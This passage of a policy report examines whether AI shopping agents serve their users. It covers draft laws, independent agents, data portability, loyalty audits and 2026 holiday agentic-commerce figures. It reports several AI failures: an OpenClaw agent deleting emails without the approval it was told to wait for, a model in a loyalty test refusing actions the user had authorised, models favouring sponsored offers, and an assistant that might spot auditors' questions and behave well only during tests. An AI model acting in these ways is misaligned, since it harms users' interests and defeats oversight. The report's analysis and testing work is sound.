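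A smaller company could build a shopping agent on one of these models and promise more in its own contract, such as never letting an undisclosed commission influence a recommendation. Companies that supply software to law firms already accept a limited role as the firm's agent. Lawyers need this to keep their clients' communications confidential under a line of cases that began in 1961, and suppliers accept the role because they could lose customers if they refused. Ordinary shoppers rarely read the terms, so they don't put this pressure on providers.

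Contracts are also hard for individuals to enforce. If steering costs a shopper 20 on a vacuum cleaner, the shopper probably won't notice, and a lawsuit would cost far more. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough even if a law gave users the right to sue.

### What lawmakers had proposed by late 2026

Neither US federal law nor EU law imposed a duty of loyalty specifically on AI assistants by late 2026. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as pending in a Senate committee. The draft text that Warner released in June, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), contains several duties:

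- An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause harm that was reasonably foreseeable, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- It may use personal data only as needed for the service the user has asked for, and never for advertising or profiling.
- It must record its actions as it takes them and show the user those records on request.
- Its provider cannot use contract terms or consent screens to escape these duties.

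Providers would register with the FTC, which could remove those that broke the rules. The FTC would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so the fine could grow with the number of people steered. In return, platforms with more than 50 million American customers would have to admit registered agents. The duties would also apply to a platform's own assistant. Alexa, for example, would have to serve the shopper's interests instead of Amazon's (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*).

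Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. A log can show that an agent booked a $300 hotel, but nobody can yet get a reliable account of why. People also want several things at once, such as low prices, quality and status, and an assistant has to guess how to weigh them. A bad recommendation could therefore be an honest mistake or disguised steering. The FTC would decide which providers could stay on the register, and Goodman warns that it has become less independent since 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire its commissioners.

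The draft would let private bodies certify agents, and regulators would presume that a certified agent was complying unless someone showed otherwise. A certifier could not get most of its income from any single provider or platform, but it could still get all its income from the industry, for example 20% from each of five providers. It might also lose business if it were stricter than its competitors.

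A loyal agent can also make expensive mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that if someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent picks one that costs far more than they expected, the bill doesn't settle whether the user, hotel, platform or provider should bear the loss.

Busch (2026) writes in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that EU law is similarly unclear about who pays for such mistakes. Busch wrote the paper for a think tank whose series receives support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some EU rules on explaining how rankings work probably already apply to agents' recommendations. Busch thinks conflicts of interest may also require "loyalty by design" obligations and disclosure of a provider's commercial relationships. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced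 rules that Busch helped write. They would make providers disclose possible conflicts, but they are only a model for legislators.

Disclosure alone may not help much. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users often can't see which offers an agent rejected, so even if they're told it earns commissions, they can't tell whether they got a bad deal. Their proposal would also forbid steering that materially harms users.

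In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which covers AI agents among many other subjects (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog wrote about the proposal in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect people well enough when they use agents.

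### Agents that no platform controls

Users could choose an assistant that no platform controls instead of policing a company with mixed motives. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish "platform agents", which serve the companies that run them, from "agent advocates", which act only for the users who control them. An advocate might run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues propose three measures to make advocates practical.

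One way is to provide public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own. A small company could build an advocate on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, but it would be at risk if that supplier changed its strategy. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduce this risk. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect the licences of Meta's and Google's open models to forbid agents that take revenue from those companies' platforms, while Chinese models have to follow government rules. Kapoor and colleagues want democratic governments to fund public alternatives. These would be expensive to keep up to date, and a government that paid for a model might also try to influence it.

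Kapoor and colleagues also call for common technical and safety standards. Each agent would carry a credential linking it to a person or company responsible for its actions. Agents from different companies would use the same open protocols, and independent "clearinghouses" would check transactions for fraud, collusion and planted instructions. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect clearinghouses to become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But an intermediary with one job can still have bargaining power, as payment card networks do over the shops that have to pay their fees.

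Open standards can also spread security problems. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, and left developers to add their own checks on who could get access. Later versions included such checks but kept them optional. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that attackers can intercept an agent's communications where developers leave these checks out. They compare this with early smartphones, whose makers took several years to stop apps from freely copying personal data.

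The remaining measure is market regulation, such as banning platforms from shutting out users' agents. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that forcing platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company that starts out building advocates may later decide that platform agents are more profitable. They think assistants have a better chance than earlier attempts to loosen platforms' control, which often failed, because an assistant can be useful without a large network of other users, and a company can build one without a platform's cooperation. Those advantages help an independent assistant get started, but they don't stop the company from accepting advertisers' money once it has millions of users. If it did, those users would need a practical way to leave.

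### Taking an assistant's memory elsewhere

An assistant gets better as it learns about its user, so a new one may be worse at first even if its technology is just as good. Suppose a familiar assistant saves its user 20 a month. A new one saves 8 in the first month and 2 more each month as it learns, so it catches up in the seventh month. Switching costs the user 12 + 10 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 42 in lost savings.

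If the familiar assistant then starts steering its user at a cost of $3 a month, a user who looks a year ahead will stay, because leaving would save $36 and cost $42. If the user could move the assistant's memory and the new assistant were worth $18 a month at first, switching would cost only $2. The old provider could then keep a user who noticed the steering only if the steering cost them less than about 17 cents a month.

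Assistants are already accumulating knowledge about their users. Kapoor and colleagues note that ChatGPT can refer to all of a user's past conversations and that Gemini can draw on a user's search history. They want governments to apply existing data portability rules to agents from the start.

Users can already take some of this information with them. ChatGPT, for instance, lets them download their past conversations. In the EU, people have a general right to obtain the data they have provided to a company and move it to another. Regulators interpret this right to cover records of what a person did, such as past purchases, but not the conclusions a company drew from them. A user could therefore transfer a record of buying three pairs of running shoes, but not the assistant's estimate of how much they would pay for a fourth.

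A new assistant given a file of old conversations also has to find the few lines that matter among thousands, and the user may have to reconnect email and payment accounts and set spending limits again. Users can ask the old assistant for a summary of the information it has about them and give that to the new one. But the old provider's model then selects what to include, and the user may not notice what is missing. The summary could also reveal health or money problems to whoever gets hold of it.

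Goodman compares such rules with a 1996 American law that made telephone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched. Regulators later extended this requirement to mobile phones, which increased competition. But every network uses phone numbers in the same way, while assistants store what they know in many different ways.

According to *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a summary of the draft bill, users could change agents freely. The draft text covers AI services as well as shops, so a service as large as ChatGPT would probably have to give a user's new agent access to the old account. But the new agent would get no more access than the user has, so it couldn't see anything the old provider had inferred and kept hidden.

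Even perfect portability helps only people who think of leaving. Most Google users in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues could easily have switched to Bing, but hadn't tried it. People who don't notice that their assistant is steering them have even less reason to look elsewhere.

### Running the assistant oneself

A user who runs an open-weight model doesn't depend on a provider that earns money from sellers. But an open-weight model can still favor sellers. Those that Maier and colleagues tested often recommended the sponsored flight because the travel site's instructions mentioned the sponsorship. People who run their own model write its instructions themselves, but its developer may still have built in a bias during training.

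The best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones in late 2026, but size is a bigger obstacle to running a model at home. With a common form of compression, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a good home computer can provide. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes and a powerful server. Small models can do well at narrow tasks. For example, the 30-billion-parameter model specially trained as a buyer beat much larger models at negotiating. But the small open models in Microsoft's simulated market were among the easiest for dishonest sellers to fool.

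A cooperative could run a larger model for its members. Suppose each server costs 30,000 a year and handles 2,000 households, and the cooperative also pays 300,000 a year for engineers:

| Households | Servers | Server cost per household | Engineers' cost per household | Total per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 15 | 150 | 165 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 15 | 6 | 21 |

In this example, the small cooperative's main problem is paying its staff rather than paying for computing. It would need many members to match the price of a commercial assistant, and those members would have to monitor the managers they hired.

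People who run their own agent also have to handle its security. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, became popular despite having no built-in safety guardrails. A security researcher at Meta reported that her OpenClaw agent deleted emails even though she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in banks and government agencies. Warner's draft bill would also treat people who run their own agent as providers, so they would have to register before using it on a large platform.

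An organisation that consumers already trust could spare them much of this work. *Building Consumer Agency*, by the American product-testing group Consumer Reports, makes the case for agents that work for people instead of "on" them. It imagines a personal advocate for everyone that could also find patterns across many consumers' problems and organise them to act together. For example, if hundreds of customers were billed the same hidden charge, their agents could bring a joint complaint, even if none of them would have complained alone.

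Greenwood's *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, hosted by Consumer Reports, describes a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare machines by his criteria, regardless of what their makers were paying. But good intentions don't necessarily create a legal duty. Greenwood's survey of contracts notes that Consumer Reports' own user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

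### Testing whether an assistant is loyal

Greenwood also built an open-source test of an agent's loyalty to its user, with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The agent gets a contract that spells out its duties and a file listing what the user has authorised, such as spending limits and approved sellers. Simple programs check clear requirements, including whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm. An AI judge then decides whether the response as a whole met the agent's duties.

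OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini met the confirmation requirement in all 47 scenarios. The AI judge passed it in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones. In some of the failures, the model refused actions the user had authorised, so an agent can also fail its user by being too cautious.

Only three of the scenarios tested whether a seller's payment influenced the agent. The model passed all three, but that is far too few to show that it would resist sponsorship in general. Greenwood had also instructed the model to be loyal, and a commercial provider might instruct it to make sales instead.

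An audit could put the same questions to two copies of an assistant that are identical except that only one has information about sponsors. If that copy recommended sponsors' products more often, the information must have caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. This would be more conclusive than comparing answers before and after a brand starts advertising.

An auditor needs to ask more questions to detect a smaller bias. Suppose the unsponsored copy recommends a brand 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% in the sponsored copy, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1,100 answers from each copy. Detecting a rise to 21% would take about 26,000 from each. An auditor can automate that many questions, but only the provider can supply the two copies, so a regulator might have to require the provider to cooperate.

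A provider might also recognise the auditors' questions and behave well only during the test. Auditors could reduce this risk by using realistic conversations and testing at unannounced times. They would also need to check for slanted questions like those in Li's experiment.

The comparison would miss an important kind of bias. If a provider trained its model on which answers earned the most from sellers, both copies would favor those answers, with or without the sponsors' information. To find this bias, auditors would need to see how the provider trained the model, or compare its answers with those of a model trained without the earnings data.

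## How much buying people had handed to assistants by late 2026

An assistant's loyalty matters more when people let it spend their money. The November 2026 sales, from Thanksgiving on the 26th to Cyber Monday on the 30th, were the first in which agents that could complete a purchase were widely available. According to Marketplace's *AI shopping agents are shifting the retail advertising landscape* (2026), these included Muse, which Meta launched in September.

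Headlines about "AI shopping" mixed three activities. A person can ask an assistant which television to buy and then shop as usual, click a link in its answer and buy the television themselves, or let an agent place the order. *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026), a page of data from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, adds a looser category of "AI-influenced" sales, meaning any purchase in which AI played some part.

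Estimates of how much buying people had handed to assistants depend heavily on what is measured. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports that Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, had projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion of $357 billion in worldwide spending that week, or 21%. Yet agents accounted for less than 1% of transactions. If both figures are right, people made almost all of the purchases in that 21% themselves.

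### Asking for advice

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them. The 54% includes anyone who had tried it once, so it is weak evidence of how often people use AI to shop. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of shoppers used AI to choose products that day. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026), a vendor's announcement, gives a lower figure of one in five, but it counts only people who started their shopping with AI. Someone who started in a shop's app and consulted a chatbot later would count only towards Manic's figure.

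Shoppers had reason to be cautious about letting assistants buy products as well as suggest them, because returning a bad purchase is more trouble than ignoring a bad suggestion. In the autumn, Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work well for games.

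Even the 23% who trusted AI with a transaction apparently delegated purchases rarely, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. If they had bought as often as everyone else and delegated just one purchase in twenty, agents would have placed more than 1% of orders. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most people used AI to find products and track deals, then clicked "buy" themselves.

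### Arriving from an assistant's link

The most widely quoted figure comes from Adobe, which sells marketing and analytics software to shops. Its *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which draws on more than a trillion visits to American retail sites, reports that AI traffic rose 91% from a year earlier. International Business Times puts the rise since 2024 at 1,373%. These figures imply that AI traffic grew almost eightfold in the first year and less than doubled in the second.

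Salesforce reported a rise of 123%, but only 67% for the United States, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). All these numbers measure growth. The share of retailers' web traffic that came from AI assistants was less than 1%, according to an analysis Wahba cites, which the consultancy Bain based on data from the web-tracking company Similarweb.

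Lagonsin (2026), in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*, reports that traffic from shopping agents on commercetools, which provides software for online shops, quadrupled in a month. An agent that checks thirty shops and buys from one adds thirty visits but only one sale, so agent traffic can grow much faster than agent purchases.

Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, reported that in the first quarter of 2026 its shops received eight times as much AI-referred traffic as a year earlier and nearly 13 times as many orders linked to AI searches, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level* (2026). If the two counts cover the same visitors, each visit had become about 1.6 times as likely to end in an order. On Black Friday, Shopify reported that sales through AI shopping agents were 3.3 times the previous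 year's. But Ehsan (2026) notes in *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* that nobody had given a dollar figure, so the multiple doesn't show what share of sales went through agents.

### Letting an agent place the order

Across the shops that use its service, Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders during the holiday week as in the 2025 peak season. It gives only this multiple for how many orders agents placed, so their share of all orders could still be very small or fairly large. If agents placed one order in a million in 2025, the new share would be about one in 5,000, and if they placed one in 50,000, it would be about one in 250.

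Estimates of the actual share vary nearly as much:

- Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*, quotes the head of Accenture Song, a marketing consultancy, who put it below 1% of American Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases and thought it could reach 10% in 2027.
- Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. These two numbers fit badly with Forter's finding that agents' orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. With orders that large, 0.4% of transactions would make up about 0.9% of the value.
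- Manic gives one order in 6,150, or 0.016%, which is about 25 times lower than Huxiu's figure.

Payment data offer a rough check on Manic's figure. Stripe, which processes online payments and runs Link, a wallet that agents can use, reported that agents' spending had reached 115 times its 1 September level, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). That is a pace of over $1 billion a year, or roughly $2.7 million a day. Huxiu cites Adobe's estimate that Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday, so agents' purchases through Stripe would be about 0.02% of that. The true share is probably higher because agents also pay in other ways, but Manic's figure looks plausible for the country as a whole. Amazon had blocked several agents, so a network of shops that admit them could well see a larger share.

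| What people did | Share | Counted among | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used AI for a shopping task | 54% | Adults | Wahba |
| Trusted AI to handle transactions | 23% | Adults | Wahba |
| Started the week's shopping with AI | 20% | Shoppers | The Agile Brand Guide |
| Reached a shop through an AI assistant | Under 1% | Retailers' web traffic | Wahba, citing Bain |
| Let an agent buy | Under 1% | US holiday weekend purchases | Lichtenberg |
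| Let an agent buy | 0.4% | Online transactions | Huxiu |
| Let an agent buy | 0.016% | Black Friday orders | Manic |

Nearly all the holiday data come from companies that sell to shops or earn money when agents buy. These companies have a reason to publicise growth, which is easy to find when the starting figure is close to zero. The estimates below 1% are more believable because reporting a small share doesn't help these companies' sales.

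FinWave Japan reports that 41% of the people who bought through agents over the long weekend had never done so before. On Black Friday, agents spent 95% more than a week earlier, made 71% more purchases and had 49% more users. The average user therefore made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. Some of these users may have just been trying agents out during the sales, so figures for an ordinary month such as February would be a better guide to habits.

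People seem to delegate larger purchases first. In Stripe's data, flights, travel and accommodation made up over 40% of agents' spending before the Black Friday sales. Retail overtook them only on Black Friday, when it reached 63%. In Forter's data, agents' travel orders averaged $509 and their food deliveries $119. This supports economists who expected people to start with big decisions. Rothschild predicted vast numbers of purchases worth less than a cent, which had not yet appeared, but he expected them only after businesses had reorganised around agents.

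### Who runs the agents that buy

Meta's Muse did place 53% of agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday, by Forter's own count:

| Agent | Orders, 23–29 November | Orders, 1 September–29 November | How it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | 47% | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (SpaceX) | 19% | 15% | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | Commerce protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | Shop's own pages |
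| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | 3% | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | Commerce protocol |

HUMAN Security, which detects automated traffic, also ranks Muse first, attributing about 70% of agents' retail activity to it (Prior 2026, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*). That figure covers activity on shops' sites, not completed orders, so it may differ from Forter's. Forter's data covers only shops that use its service, and Amazon's own assistant isn't on its list. Muse therefore leads among agents that visit other companies' shops, and that market is still tiny. If agents placed 0.4% of orders, Muse placed about 0.2%.

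Meta achieved this in under three months. ChatGPT has far more users, but it placed about a third as many orders as Muse on Forter's network, so a large audience evidently doesn't guarantee a lead in buying. A newcomer can overtake established assistants, though Meta is not an ordinary newcomer. 林 (2026) reports in *Meta 旗下 AI 助理 Muse 橫掃電商訂單 囊括逾半自動下單市占* that Meta has built Muse into Instagram's direct messages in the United States, Japan and other countries, where it reaches people who weren't looking for a shopping agent.

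Muse's rise also changed how agents reach shops. The share of agent orders placed through commerce protocols, with the shop's agreement, fell from 85% in the week of 7 September to 20% by late November. Most agent orders now depend on shops tolerating software that clicks through their pages. Forter advises shops not to block such agents along with other bots, and it sells the kind of screening they would use instead.

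In November, Amazon and Meta were negotiating an end to Amazon's block. According to 林, they mainly disagreed about how to share advertising revenue and who would control search results. An agreement could improve Muse users' outside options by letting them see Amazon's offers. It could also give both companies a stake in the order in which Muse shows products. Muse's users give Meta its bargaining power but have no part in the negotiation, just as Apple's users had no part in its deal to make Google the default search engine.

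Meta has two ways to profit when Muse buys something. It plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A Meta executive quoted by 林 said that Muse also raises the share of people who buy after seeing one of Meta's existing ads, so the company was in no hurry to put ads inside the assistant. Meta is also adding Muse to Instagram's short videos, where it can recognise a product a creator recommends and help the viewer order it.

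Suppose a shop pays Meta to advertise a lamp for $50, and a viewer asks Muse to buy it. If Muse orders it from that shop, the shop gets the sale and Meta can charge a fee. If Muse finds the same lamp elsewhere for $40, the viewer saves $10, but the shop has paid for an ad that led to a competitor's sale. Keeping ads out of Muse's answers wouldn't remove this conflict, because the viewer saw the ad before asking. Meta requires the user's explicit approval before Muse orders anything. This prevents unwanted purchases, but a user could still approve the $50 lamp without learning about the cheaper one.

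These are motives, and the order data doesn't show that Muse has acted on them. A test would need to compare how often Muse looks for a lower price when the user arrives from an ad with how often it does so when the user names the product.

### Whether assisted shoppers paid less

These holiday figures mostly measure how much people spent, which is what shops want to know. None compares what people with and without an assistant paid for the same product. Wahba reports that, by Walmart's own figures, users of its assistant, Sparky, placed orders 35% larger than average. Wahba also cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's assistant brought in an extra $12 billion of sales in 2025. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that people who used AI for most or all of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46% more than average.

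These shoppers may have spent more without overpaying, because they had more money or used AI for more expensive purchases. Suppose people buying directly book one flight at $500 and order nine meals at $100 each, for an average order of $140. People using agents book one flight and order one meal, paying 10% less for each ($450 and $90). Their average order is $270, almost twice as large, even though they paid less for both the flight and the meal.

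Shoppers could also be losing out without the figures showing it. A shop's own assistant that persuades a customer to buy a more expensive coffee machine raises the average order value, whether or not the machine suits the customer better. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to give an assistant to a random half of a group of shoppers, ask everyone to buy from the same list, and compare the final prices, including fees and delivery. They would also need to count returns and time spent, since someone might reasonably pay $3 more to avoid an hour of searching.

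Without such a comparison, the most direct estimate of what an assistant saves its user is still $8.70 a day, from the simulated car rental market. Evidence from actual buyers of life insurance shows that easier comparison can lower prices, but it comes from 1990s websites.

### Disputing bills and cancelling subscriptions

Savings should be easier to measure when an assistant tries to lower an existing bill. If it gets a customer's broadband price down from $80 a month to $65, the receipts show a saving of $15 a month. It is harder to tell whether the customer would have got the same discount by asking for it.

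DoNotPay sells automated help with consumer disputes. Its founder, Joshua Browder, said in 2016 that its chatbot, which then followed fixed rules instead of using a language model, had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 parking tickets in London and New York. This 64% success rate doesn't show how much the chatbot helped, because drivers with good grounds for appeal were probably the most likely to use it, and some would have won with a letter of their own.

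DoNotPay later advertised an AI service as a substitute for a human lawyer. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the case.

Cancelling a subscription gives a clearer result, because the charges either stop or continue. A provider could report how many cancellations its users requested and how many of those permanently stopped the charges. The second number might be much lower where sellers insist on a phone call, as it was in the simulated rental market.
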